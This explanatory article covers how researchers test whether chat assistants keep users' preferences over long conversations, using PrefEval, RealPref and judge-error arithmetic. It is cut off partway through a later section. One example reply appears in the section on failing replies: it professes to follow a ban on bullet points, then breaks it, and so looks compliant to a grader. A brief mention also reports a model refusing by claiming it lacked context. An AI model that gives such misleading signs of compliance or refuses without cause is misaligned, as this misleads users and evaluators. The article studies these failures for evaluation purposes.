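# Measuring whether chat assistants adapt to users over long conversations

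## What it means for an assistant to adapt to a user

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers written messages using a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue the text it receives. In long conversations, users mention what they like, how they want answers written and what they never want to see. An assistant adapts to its user when these remarks shape its later replies in the way the user meant.

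Researchers test whether an assistant adapts to a user by placing a request early in a conversation and examining a reply much later. They count the distance in turns, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. In the tests from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the user states a preference, unrelated turns follow, and the last message asks a question whose ordinary answer would conflict with that preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans.

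Suppose a user writes at turn 2 that they dislike crowded places, want replies under 80 words and never want bullet points. The conversation moves on to a tax form, a broken dishwasher and a speech for a cousin's wedding. At turn 40, the user asks for a weekend plan in Venice without repeating any of these preferences.

### What the model reads at turn 40

Chatting does not change the model. For each reply, the assistant's software passes the model the conversation so far as text, and a message from turn 2 can affect the reply at turn 40 only through that text. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can read at once, and according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the reply in progress counts towards that limit. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

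Current Claude models have context windows of up to a million tokens. In the conversations Zhao and colleagues used, 10 turns came to about 3,000 tokens and 300 turns to about 103,000. A similar chat would reach turn 40 at around 13,000 tokens, a little over one per cent of a million-token window, so the user's message would still be there word for word. In far longer chats it may not be. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can drop the oldest turns first, and it offers developers a service that replaces early turns with a summary. If that summary mentions the crowds but omits the ban on bullet points, the ban is no longer in the model's context.

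Users can also store requests outside the conversation, in custom instructions or in memory. Custom instructions are a short text that the user writes once and ChatGPT applies to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters for the Free and Go plans and 5,000 for the other plans. With memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant draws on past chats, saved details and sometimes files or connected apps, and selects what seems relevant to a given reply. It does not keep every detail. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends custom instructions for stable matters such as tone and format, and memory for recurring facts about the user. On that advice, the word limit and the ban on bullet points belong in the instructions, and the dislike of crowds could go in either place. Both features add text to the model's context window,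 which helps a request reach the model but does not guarantee that the reply will follow it.

### Why an early request competes with everything after it

Language models of this type use a mechanism called attention, which assigns weights to the earlier tokens for each new token and mixes in information from them in proportion. The weights add up to one, so a longer text divides the same total among more tokens. If the user's three requests took up 30 of 13,000 tokens and the model spread its attention evenly, they would get about 0.2 per cent of it. Trained models spread it unevenly, and much of their ability depends on that. Still, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an "attention budget" that every added token uses up part of, with a gradual loss of precision.

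Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the dilution in small models by giving a model two different openings, following each with the same human-written text, and tracking how much the model's internal states still differed after *t* tokens. The difference shrank roughly as *t* to the power −α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond their first layers. At those rates, each tenfold increase in the length of the text leaves about 20% to 28% of the difference. Xiang compares this to friends who open a long conversation by remarking that a particular day, say Wednesday or Thursday, looks nice. Hours later, nobody could tell from the recent talk which day it was, even though the remark is still part of the conversation.

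It would be a mistake to apply those numbers to commercial assistants, because the models were small and Xiang held the later text fixed. In a real chat, the later text includes the assistant's own replies, and a long run of replies without bullet points is itself a strong cue to write the next one without them.

The same mechanism can work against the user. One slip at turn 6 leaves an example of the wrong format in the context window. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a language model inspect 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. It flagged 14.3 per cent of the replies for wrongly carrying something over from earlier ones. In the most common kind of error, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had since asked for something else. The researchers then took the 96 flagged cases in the three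 main categories, replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, and generated the answers again. The fault disappeared in all 96. Because the researchers reran only the flagged cases, some faults would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, but hardly all of them. The content of the earlier replies seems to have mattered more than their length.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asks that every reply begin with the letter r and stay under 200 words. The ordinary model complies at turn 1 but fails to start with r at turns 4 and 10. By turn 10, thousands of tokens of its own replies have followed the instruction. This is a single example, chosen to demonstrate a remedy.

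A model also has a default style, which it uses when the user has asked for nothing in particular. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the system prompt that the company puts before conversations in its own apps. The prompt allows bullet points where the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity", which a weekend plan arguably is, but requires Claude to leave them out if the user has asked for that. At turn 40, both this permission and the user's ban from 38 turns earlier are relevant to the reply. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) sums up earlier studies in which models drifted back towards their defaults as conversations grew longer.

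Accuracy tends to fall over long conversations, but *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in its experiments, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled.

### Three kinds of request

A user's dislike of crowds is a preference, meaning something the user likes, dislikes or wants the assistant to take into account. It doesn't require any particular wording, and it is irrelevant to a question about a dishwasher. To respect it when the user asks about Venice, the model has to connect it with what it learned in training about St Mark's Square in summer.

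The 80-word limit is a style instruction, a request about how the assistant should write, and it applies to nearly every reply whatever the topic. The ban on bullet points is a negative constraint, a request never to do something. The ban also concerns writing, so the two categories overlap, but a single bullet point breaks it, while an 85-word reply nearly meets the limit. The assistant also complies with the ban without changing anything when it would have written plain prose anyway.

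All three are standing requests, while the Venice plan is a task that one reply can complete. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, illustrate the difference with a restaurant search. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is an immediate request. Asking for only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search sets a rule, and telling the assistant to switch to French ones if it finds none updates that rule. A standing request, as they define it, must also be possible to satisfy at every turn tested, and it applies only until the user changes or withdraws it.

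### Four conditions, and five replies that fail

This reply to the Venice question keeps all three requests:

> Take an early boat to Torcello on Saturday and see the basilica before the day-trippers arrive. Walk through northern Cannaregio in the evening. On Sunday, walk through the far end of Castello to San Pietro, which few visitors reach, and have a late lunch nearby.

An assistant's reply shows adaptation only if it differs because of what the user said, and if that difference lasts, stays within the cases the user meant, and changes when the user changes. Judging this requires facts outside the reply.

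The cause is the hardest of these to see. Consider a shorter answer:

> See St Mark's Square at seven, before the crowds arrive, then lose yourself in the lanes of Dorsoduro. Spend Sunday on the islands.

A reply about Venice that is brief, has no bullet points and mentions crowds may still not be adapted to the user. Advice on avoiding crowds is common for Venice, and if the model gives the same answer to people who never mentioned them, the user's request had no effect. Checking this requires a second run without that request. *SteerX* (2025) defines the effect of personalization causally, as the change in the output when the task stays the same but the user is replaced with a generic one who has no individual preferences.

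A difference can also be real and short-lived. Say the assistant steered the user away from a packed street market at turn 5, and at turn 40 it writes this:

> Start at the Rialto Bridge at noon, when it is liveliest. Queue for the Doge's Palace after lunch, and end the day with the crowds in St Mark's Square.

The answer is still short and free of bullet points, so the assistant is following two of the user's requests but has stopped following a third. A single grade for "follows the user" would not show this difference.

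Scope fails in the other direction:

> Venice is crowded in every season, so it would not suit you. Spend the weekend in a quiet village in the hills instead.

An assistant over-corrects when it applies a request more strongly than the user asked, or to cases they did not mean. If a user who dislikes crowds asks for a plan in Venice, the assistant should choose quieter parts of the city rather than steer them away from it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which a model answered a general finance question correctly but added the user's age and tight budget, which the definition did not need. Over-applying requests and ignoring them are both old problems. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions in 2023, it warned that ChatGPT might overlook them "or apply them when not intended". *PairPref* (2026) accounts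 for both problems by scoring a model on the gap between how often it uses a preference where it fits and how often it uses it where it does not. A model that always uses the preference scores zero, as does one that never uses it.

For the last condition, suppose the user writes at turn 30 that a trip to a carnival has changed their mind and they now love a crowd. Ten turns later the assistant answers:

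> Stay well away from St Mark's and the Rialto. Torcello and the far end of Castello will give you the quiet you like.

The model has retrieved something the user really wrote, but it is out of date. Users do not always state a change so plainly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct frameworks, but never restates the preference.

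One more reply fails in a way that is easy to mistake for success. This time the user repeats the requests at turn 40, and the assistant writes:

> Thank you for the reminder! A calm weekend, then, and no bullet points.
>
> - Saturday: Torcello and northern Cannaregio
> - Sunday: San Pietro di Castello

The response opens by agreeing to the request, but breaks it two lines later with a list. A grader looking for signs that the model had understood the request would still find them in the opening.

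### Judges, base rates and chance scores

A few lines of code can count words and find bullet points, but deciding whether a plan avoids crowds takes judgement. Because there are thousands of replies to grade, researchers usually rely on an LLM judge, which is a language model that receives the request and another model's reply and returns a verdict. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand and found that 5 per cent were wrong.

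Judges can also make one kind of mistake more often than another. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers that other models had deliberately written to obey or break a constraint. The judge they adopted caught 98.8 per cent of the violations but recognised only 88.3 per cent of the answers that obeyed. If those answers were labelled correctly, an assistant that always obeyed could still score below 90 per cent. Even a correct verdict may not mean a satisfied user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that automatic graders do not reliably match people's choices between replies that draw on stored memory.

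The base rate is how often a reply would satisfy, or break, a request that nobody had made. If 60 per cent of a model's Venice plans contain no bullet points when the user has not mentioned them, and 70 per cent contain none after the user bans them, then the ban accounts for ten percentage points and the other 60 would have occurred without it. Canaverde and colleagues discarded easy constraints, such as "Answer in proper English", for this reason. They collected answers to 100 tasks without stating the constraint, and kept the constraint only if every judge found that at least 70 per cent of the answers failed to meet it.

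Multiple-choice tests have a simpler baseline, the score expected from random guessing. One of Zhao and colleagues' tasks has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. *HorizonBench* has five, so guessing would score 20 per cent, and ten of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested scored below that. A model can score worse than chance when the wrong options are attractive. In *HorizonBench*, one wrong option is often a preference the user used to hold, and the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the full history.

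## How a test of lasting preferences is built and graded

The hardest part of building a test is finding questions whose ordinary answer would conflict with the user's preference. Most questions can't show whether a preference has lasted. For example, if a user who dislikes crowds asks how to descale a kettle, any sensible answer respects the dislike.

Zhao and colleagues built PrefEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) made up of such questions. In one item, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand, where cooks often use peanuts. In another, a user with a phobia of birds wants an interactive pet for a flat.

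### Making the test items

The researchers used Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, to write about 10,000 pairs, each containing a user preference and a question, on 20 everyday topics, from hotels to pets. Human labellers, using language models, removed questions that contradicted the preference, already pointed to the right answer, or couldn't be answered because a detail such as the place was missing. The researchers also sampled answers from five models that weren't given the preference, and favoured pairs where those answers violated the preference most often. That left about 3,000 pairs. The researchers chose 1,000 of these by hand, roughly 50 per topic.

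Sampling answers without the preference keeps the base rate low, so a model that ignores the user can't get a high score by luck.

Every preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items in all. In the explicit form, the user states it in one sentence. In the choice-based form, the user asks an easier question, the assistant offers several options, and the user picks the one that fits. A user who dislikes pixel art, for example, chooses *Horizon Zero Dawn* over *Undertale*, *Stardew Valley* and *Celeste*, and says only that the others don't appeal. In the persona-driven form, the user mentions the preference in passing, in a single sentence during four to eight turns about something else. For example, a school librarian planning a reading event mentions that they like a bookshop with a café that sells gluten-free snacks.

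Zhao and colleagues concede that in the choice-based form, a choice doesn't always show the reason for it. The person who picked *Horizon Zero Dawn*, for example, might simply like open worlds.

The researchers then put unrelated conversation, called filler turns, between the preference and the question. They used random stretches of up to about 100,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models. The preference normally comes at the very beginning and the question at the very end.

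The model then either answers the question in its own words or chooses among four options, one that fits the preference and three that conflict with it.

### Four checks and four kinds of error

A free answer needs a judge, and PrefEval used Claude 3 Sonnet again. It put four separate yes-or-no questions to the judge about each reply:

- Does the reply break the preference?
- Does it mention any preference at all? Here the judge does not see what the user actually said. It copies out the words in which the reply refers to a preference.
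- Do those copied words differ from the user's real preference? If so, the model has hallucinated a preference, which means it has made one up.
- Does the reply give real help, without apologising for a lack of memory?

The combination of answers determines the type of error. The last column shows how the rules apply to replies to the Venice question from turn 40.

| Error | Breaks it? | Mentions one? | Made up? | Helps? | Example |
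|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Yes | No | – | Yes | "See the Rialto at noon, when it is liveliest." |
| Hallucinated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Since you love nightlife, try the busiest bars by the Rialto." |
| Inconsistent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | "Since you dislike crowds, start in St Mark's Square at noon." |
| Unhelpful | No | Either | – | No | "I'm sorry, I have no record of what you like." |

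When a reply violates the user's preference, checking whether it mentions that preference correctly helps show why. If the reply mentions no preference, there is no evidence that the model recalled it. If the reply states the right preference and still violates it, the model had the information but failed to act on it. Unhelpful replies have their own category because a refusal violates no preference, so a model could otherwise get full marks by declining every question.

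A reply passes if it falls into none of the four categories. It doesn't have to mention the preference, so a plan built around Torcello and the far end of Castello would pass. That plan would pass even if the model wrote the same one for everybody.

The rules have no category for a reply that both breaks the preference and is unhelpful. The first check has a more awkward gap. The judge is instructed to answer "yes" if a reply contradicts the preference without giving a reason or acknowledging the preference at all, and "no" if the reply acknowledges the preference and explains the conflict. Neither instruction covers a reply that acknowledges the preference and then breaks it without explanation, which is the inconsistent error. The judge did find inconsistent errors, so it must have answered "yes" in some of these cases, but nobody can tell from the instructions how many it missed. The helpfulness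 check is harsh because a reply that only asks the user for more details fails, although a good travel agent might well begin that way.

### What the models of 2024 did

Zhao and colleagues tested ten models that were current in 2024, so the scores are now out of date. The models respected an explicit preference in about 80 per cent of free-form answers with no filler, but in below 30 per cent after five turns of filler.

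The paper's best-known result is that accuracy falls below 10 per cent after ten turns for most models. This is true of the restaurant questions, where eight of the ten models scored under 10 per cent. A fairer summary is the average over all 20 topics, which was still low, at between 9.7 and 17.4 per cent for the six models that went through the full test.

Even that result probably includes some generic answers that happened to fit the user's preference. The same six models followed between 21 and 42 per cent of the preferences about pets, but at most 11 per cent of those about restaurants. A generic list of pets for a flat will often leave out birds anyway, while a generic list of restaurants in Rome will almost always include somewhere that serves gluten.

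The researchers then tried adding one sentence after the question, asking the model to take the earlier discussion into account and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference". This reminder does not say what the preference is. These are the scores on the restaurant questions:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
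| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, adding a sentence with no new facts about the user raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7 to 91 per cent. The model must still have had access to the preference but had not been using it. At 300 turns, the same sentence did not improve the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers, stayed at 98 per cent.

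Each figure rests on only about 50 questions, so a gap of a few points means little. The GPT-4o figures for 300 turns are also doubtful because, according to the accompanying text, the researchers did not run that model at that length due to cost. Even with the reminder, not every model did well in short conversations. Across all topics at ten turns, Claude 3 Sonnet reached 99 per cent with it, but Llama 3 70B reached only 46.

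A reminder also changes what the test measures, because the assistant no longer has to notice on its own that a question about restaurants relates to an allergy mentioned earlier. A user who has to add the reminder to every question gains little over repeating the allergy.

Zhao and colleagues also tried having models criticise and rewrite their own drafts, and showing them five worked examples, but neither method worked as well as the plain reminder. The best method for most models was retrieval, in which a separate program finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and places them next to it. At 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 70 per cent across all topics with retrieval, compared with 55 per cent with the reminder.

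Help also changed the kinds of errors models made. Most failures without help were answers that showed no awareness of the user's preference. When given help, models began to invent preferences or to state the right one and then violate it, and Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer because it supposedly lacked context.

Preferences that the user only implied were harder to follow. With the reminder and ten filler turns, Claude 3 Haiku followed 92 per cent of the explicit preferences and 61 per cent of the persona-driven ones.

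Claude 3 Sonnet unexpectedly followed the original preference more often when the researchers scattered preferences on other topics through the conversation, and the more they added, the better it did. Adding a preference that conflicted with the original helped even more than adding an unrelated one. The researchers conjecture that a conversation full of preferences leads the model to treat all of them as constraints on its answers. That seems plausible for the unrelated preferences. In the conflict experiment, however, the original preference always came after the one that contradicted it, so a model that followed the latest statement on the subject would have done well.

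### Where PrefEval stands in 2026

Researchers now use PrefEval to test memory systems, which keep notes on a user so that the model need not reread everything. *From Volume to Value* (2026) used PrefEval's explicit preferences to test one that runs on the user's own device. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reported scores after 50 filler turns, mostly for systems built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. When given the whole conversation, this model scored 32 per cent on explicit preferences and 26 per cent on implicit ones. With the paper's own system, which learns rules for what to keep in its notes about each user, it scored 89 and 69 per cent.

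So good notes can make up for much of a small model's weakness, and implied preferences remain much harder than stated ones. We can't tell from these figures, let alone from the 2024 scores, how a leading assistant of late 2026 would do without notes or reminders.

Another limit of PrefEval is that every question calls for the user's preference, so a model that applied the preference in every reply would lose no points. *PairPref* also includes situations in which the assistant should set the preference aside.

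### RealPref: invented lives and longer histories

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark built around 100 invented people. Each has a job, a biography and a list of life events, whereas a user in PrefEval is defined by little more than a single preference. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the material and the researchers checked it. Each person has ten preferences, each with an event that gave rise to it. The researchers asked for preferences that common sense would not predict, including some unhealthy ones, because a model could guess a common preference such as disliking fast food.

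Each person also has three unexpressed preferences that follow from the others. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics, cooks at home and hikes for exercise might want eco-friendly cleaning products. This brings the total to 1,300.

The ten original preferences appear in four ways, from most to least direct. For example, a user who finds gyms dull and would rather dance can say so outright, mention it during a longer chat, or imply it by remarking that the thought of a treadmill puts them to sleep. In the least direct version, the user asks for gym advice in one session and in a later one describes a dance event that was more fun than any workout. No single session in this version is supposed to reveal the preference.

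RealPref has six versions of the conversation history:

| History | Filler between the user's own sessions | Filler after them | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | none | none | 2,000 |
| Normal | 35,000 | none | 37,000 |
| Long | 70,000 | none | 72,000 |
| Very long | 140,000 | none | 142,000 |
| Extended | 35,000 | 105,000 | 142,000 |
| Extreme | 35,000 | 210,000 | 247,000 |

Two of the histories have the same length and differ only in where the filler goes, so their scores show the effect of a preference's age separately from the effect of length. PrefEval can't separate the two because adding filler makes the text longer and the preference older at the same time. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, both from August 2025, got worse with every increase from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and worse again when most of the filler moved to the end. Models therefore do worse when the preference is further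 back, even if the length stays the same.

Among the other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, declined as the history grew but not reliably when the filler moved. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no reliable decline, but this is not a sign of robustness. Guo and colleagues suggest that most models other than the GPT-5 pair hardly used the preferences in free answers to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

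The same caution applies to explicitness, because its effect varied by model. The GPT-5 models did best with direct statements, less well with mentions in a longer chat, and worst with the two implicit versions, which did not reliably differ from each other. For Llama 3.3 70B and the largest Qwen3 model tested, how the user expressed the preference made no consistent difference.

At 142,000 tokens, the GPT-5 models gained about as much from a one-line reminder as from worked examples or retrieval. At 247,000, retrieval helped most. Roughly the same pattern appeared in 2024 at shorter lengths.

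All models did worse on preferences that users had never expressed, but it's not clear that this is a flaw. A model that doesn't infer a user's taste in cleaning products from their taste in cosmetics may be missing a real pattern, or it may be avoiding an unsupported guess.

### Grading by code, by options or by judge

Code grades the same reply the same way every time, and anyone can read it to see what it will miss. For instance, a script that detects lists by looking for lines that begin with a hyphen will miss numbered lists. Code can't assess what a reply recommends, so PrefEval and RealPref both need another way to grade.

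Multiple-choice questions are nearly as easy to grade as answers checked by code, and they work for any preference, but models score much higher on them than on free answers. After about 3,000 tokens of PrefEval conversation with no reminder of the preference, six models picked the right option 42 to 74 per cent of the time but respected the preference in 10 to 17 per cent of their free answers.

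Zhao and colleagues nonetheless found a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks, so one score accounts for about half the variation in the other, and they recommend multiple choice as a quick substitute. They calculated the correlation across six models, five methods and twelve conversation lengths, and some of the agreement surely comes from things that affect both scores, such as a reminder or a very long conversation. This makes multiple choice a risky way to rank two similar models.

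The options can also reveal the correct answer. In one RealPref item, the user asks for ways to stay active, and the options are community dance events, gym classes several nights a week, a daily home workout programme and a weightlifting schedule. Three of them are routines, so a model can guess that the fourth is probably right without knowing the user's preference. This happens whenever the preference is a dislike, because the wrong options then all contain the disliked thing. PrefEval's options have a similar structure.

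To control for this, Guo and colleagues made a true-or-false version of each question, which presents one option and asks whether it would suit the user. They gave both versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without any conversation history. It scored 56.3 per cent on multiple choice, where random guessing would give 25, and 54.6 per cent on true-or-false, where guessing would give 50. A model can therefore score about 31 points above chance on the multiple-choice version without knowing anything about the user.

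Both versions leave about the same room to tell good models from bad ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received only the relevant conversation, it scored 95 to 97 per cent on each version, about 40 points above the blind score. The advantage of the true-or-false version is that its blind score is close to the score expected from random guessing. Reporting the blind score next to every multiple-choice result would serve much the same purpose.

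True-or-false scores were usually lower than multiple-choice scores. Free answers separated the models most clearly, with the two GPT-5 models well ahead, and they are also what users get. The remaining question is how much the judge's mistakes distort the score.

Suppose a judge recognises a share *s* of the replies that obey a preference and catches a share *v* of those that break it. If a share *p* of the replies really obey, then

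score = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)

For the judge that Canaverde and colleagues adopted, *s* was 0.883 and *v* was 0.988. With these values, an assistant that obeyed 10 per cent of the time would score 9.9 per cent, but one that scored 80 per cent would actually have obeyed about 90 per cent of the time. Such a strict judge distorts scores little when models rarely obey, and underrates them more as they improve.

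A lenient judge makes an assistant's score too high. The 5 per cent error rate of PrefEval's judge doesn't show whether it was strict or lenient. If it wrongly passed 5 per cent of the responses that broke a preference and wrongly failed 5 per cent of those that followed one, an assistant that scored 10 per cent would really have followed preferences less than 6 per cent of the time. Because the error rate comes from 200 checked verdicts, the true rate could easily be between about 2 and 9 per cent.

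RealPref's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gives marks from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail. Its marks correlated at 0.88 with human marks on 100 replies, and at 0.86 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on 2,000. This is good evidence that the judge can rank replies, but weaker evidence that its marks are accurate, since a judge that marked every reply one point too high would still correlate perfectly. The human graders had worked on the benchmark, so they knew what its authors were looking for.

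The judge's grading criteria matter at least as much. RealPref grades replies separately on awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. Every awareness mark above the lowest requires the reply to mention the preference, so a reply that recommends Torcello without mentioning it risks the bottom mark, although PrefEval would pass it. The top mark for alignment goes to replies "consistently centered on the preference", but a user who has mentioned crowds once may not want an entire weekend plan to focus on them.

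Model judges can also miss differences that people notice. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Matters*, compared five versions of a shopping assistant and had GPT-4o mark whole conversations from 1 to 5. Two versions tied at 4.82, but five human users gave them 4.60 and 3.40. The version users preferred drew on descriptions of product photos, and Gao and colleagues suspect that a judge working only from text overlooked the benefit. Five people are too few to settle the matter. But the judge also gave every version a perfect 5.00 for consistency of tone, including the one with no access to past conversation or product data, so that score couldn't distinguish between them.

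### Invented users and pasted conversation

Almost nothing in these benchmarks comes from people who hold the preferences being tested, and an obvious objection is that invented users' preferences are too consistent and too neatly explained. One of RealPref's users, for example, prefers herbal tea to sugary drinks because she values a balanced lifestyle, a conclusion she reached after sugary drinks left her sluggish at a beauty workshop. Real people often give no reason for a preference, or they act against it, such as by saying they want a quiet hotel and then booking a cheap one above a bar.

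To check how plausible their users seem, Guo and colleagues had evaluators compare material from RealPref and PrefEval without knowing the source. The evaluators found RealPref's more plausible in 69 of 100 comparisons and less plausible in 13. The researchers acknowledge that their newer generating model gave RealPref an advantage. The comparison also doesn't establish how closely RealPref's users resemble real ones.

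A test may also favour the model used to build and grade it. In PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the candidate preferences, graded the replies and took the test, and with the reminder it had the highest score of the six fully tested models. It may have deserved that score. Li and colleagues, who used three models to write *HorizonBench*, found that Claude and OpenAI models scored slightly lower, if anything, on items from their own family. But *HorizonBench* is multiple choice, so this result doesn't show whether a model grades its own free-form answers fairly.

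PrefEval's filler turns come from other people's real conversations with other models. Huang and colleagues found that an assistant's earlier replies are a source of faults, but the model under test wrote none of the replies it reads, so its own mistakes can't build up. This makes the test easier than real use. RealPref's filler may make the task easier still, because GPT-4.1 wrote it to avoid anything personal, so any personal remark stands out.

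In other respects the test is harder than real use. A real user who was sent to a packed market at turn 5 would complain, and the complaint would restate the preference. Over 40 turns, someone who dislikes crowds will also tend to mention related things, and PrefEval's result with extra preferences suggests that this would help. It is hard to say whether the ways the test is harder and the ways it is easier cancel out.

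Most real conversations with chat assistants are much shorter than a test with 300 filler turns. Guo and colleagues cite WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, in which the average conversation has about 2.5 turns and only 3.7 per cent go beyond ten. Such a test represents a rare kind of chat, or perhaps a user whose many short chats reach the model together through memory.

The best argument for planting preferences is that researchers then know the right answer. In a log of real conversations, they can't tell what the user wanted at turn 40 unless the user said it again, and then the model no longer has to remember it. Researchers can also remove a planted preference to see what the model would have written without it, or move it further back while keeping everything else the same. Guo and colleagues accept less realism in exchange for this control, and describe RealPref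 as a "controlled diagnostic benchmark" and not a full simulation of user behaviour.

That defence works for comparisons but not for absolute scores. If the same model does worse when the same preference lies further back, tidy users and borrowed filler are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both runs had them. But a score of 10 per cent on PrefEval does not mean that assistants ignore nine out of ten preferences in ordinary use, partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that were easy to get wrong.

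Some newer benchmarks, such as AlpsBench, start from real conversations instead. Another, *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), takes a person's preferences about process from naturalistic interaction with an AI and tests whether those preferences carry over from one task to another. Guo and colleagues propose following real users on a live platform over a long period. Researchers could then ask the users, at turn 40, whether they still want to avoid the crowds.

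## Was the request forgotten, or remembered and not followed?

Suppose the user still wants to avoid crowds, but the assistant sends them to the Rialto at noon. The reply doesn't show why. The message from turn 2 may have dropped out of the context window, or the model may have had it and written its usual Venice plan anyway. Perhaps the model doesn't know which parts of Venice are quiet, in which case it would have failed at turn 3 as well. A better memory feature would help only if the message had dropped out of the context window.

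To find the cause, researchers can return to the same point in the conversation, change one thing and generate the reply again. They need to do this many times, because a model's replies vary.

### Four checks on a missed request

One check is to delete the request and measure how often the replies meet it anyway. If the original replies do no better than this base rate, the request no longer has any effect. For example, in *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering the output of language models, two of the methods compared scored 0.14 and 0.20 by turn 10 when the instruction came only at the start, while the model with no steering scored 0.16.

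Another check is to ask the model to repeat the request, with a question such as "What did I say I dislike?" Testers have to ask this in a copy of the conversation, because the answer would otherwise remind the model of the request. If the model can't answer, it can no longer retrieve the request, and its failure to follow the request counts as forgetting. If it answers correctly, the request is still in the context window and the model can retrieve it.

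The researcher can also restate the request right next to the Venice question. This shows whether the model can follow the request at all. It can't show whether the model had forgotten the request or ignored it, because restating it should help in both cases. PrefEval's reminder was a weaker version of this check because it didn't state the preference.

Finally, the researcher can remove the filler turns so that the Venice question comes right after the request. Unlike restating the request, this brings it closer to the question without giving it extra emphasis.

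The table applies these checks to the Venice question, with invented results for 20 runs of each version.

| Version of turn 40 | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 plans avoid crowds | – |
| Request deleted | 3 plans avoid crowds | A large remaining effect of the request |
| Model repeats the request | 20 answers name crowds | Loss of the request from the context window |
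| Request restated | 18 plans avoid crowds | Ignorance of the quiet parts of Venice |
| Filler turns removed | 17 plans avoid crowds | A need for extra emphasis |

In this example, the model could find the request at turn 40 and could follow it, but it hardly used the request after 37 turns about other things. If the model had failed to name crowds, the diagnosis would have been forgetting. If restating the request had worked but removing the filler had not, the model would have needed more emphasis on the request rather than a shorter conversation.

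A model may also succeed in a short conversation but fail in a long one, even with the request right next to the question. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding. They put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts and the question. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 per cent lower. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was only blank space, and when the facts came immediately before the question. In one example with 25,000 blank spaces, a model worked out that *x*2 was 100, then wrote three lines later that it did not have the value of *x*2.

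With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost only one point on the general-knowledge problems, but Claude 3.5 lost 68. These problems have right answers, so they may be a poor guide to how models treat a user's tastes. Still, if a model fails to follow a request that was restated in a long conversation, researchers should test the same request in a short one before concluding that the model can't follow it.

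A model can also miss a request when there is no earlier conversation. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a writing task with a format rule, such as an essay entirely in capital letters, and then added more work to the same message. Code checked the format. The models followed 86 to 89 per cent of the rules when given only the writing task, and 67 to 72 per cent when the message also contained five arithmetic problems.

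Mittal then put each rule under a heading that marked it as important and ended the message with a reminder. With the same number of arithmetic problems, the models now followed 93 to 100 per cent of the rules. However, this version left out the original writing task, so some of the improvement may have come from the models having less to do.

### Models that can repeat the instructions they break

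*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) provides the clearest early evidence against simple forgetting. Han built about 1,100 conversations in which later requests depend on earlier ones, a dependence many older tests lacked. On one of those older tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 7.94 out of 10 whether it saw the whole conversation or only the latest message, so forgetting the earlier messages would not have lowered its average score.

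Han's conversations cover nine kinds of task. For example, a user states dietary restrictions in the first message and later asks for the lowest-calorie recipe on a list, so the model has to skip recipes that break the restrictions. Other users ask the model to keep something secret, then request an email where the secret would naturally come up. In a separate memory task, the model has to repeat one of the earlier instructions, such as the third.

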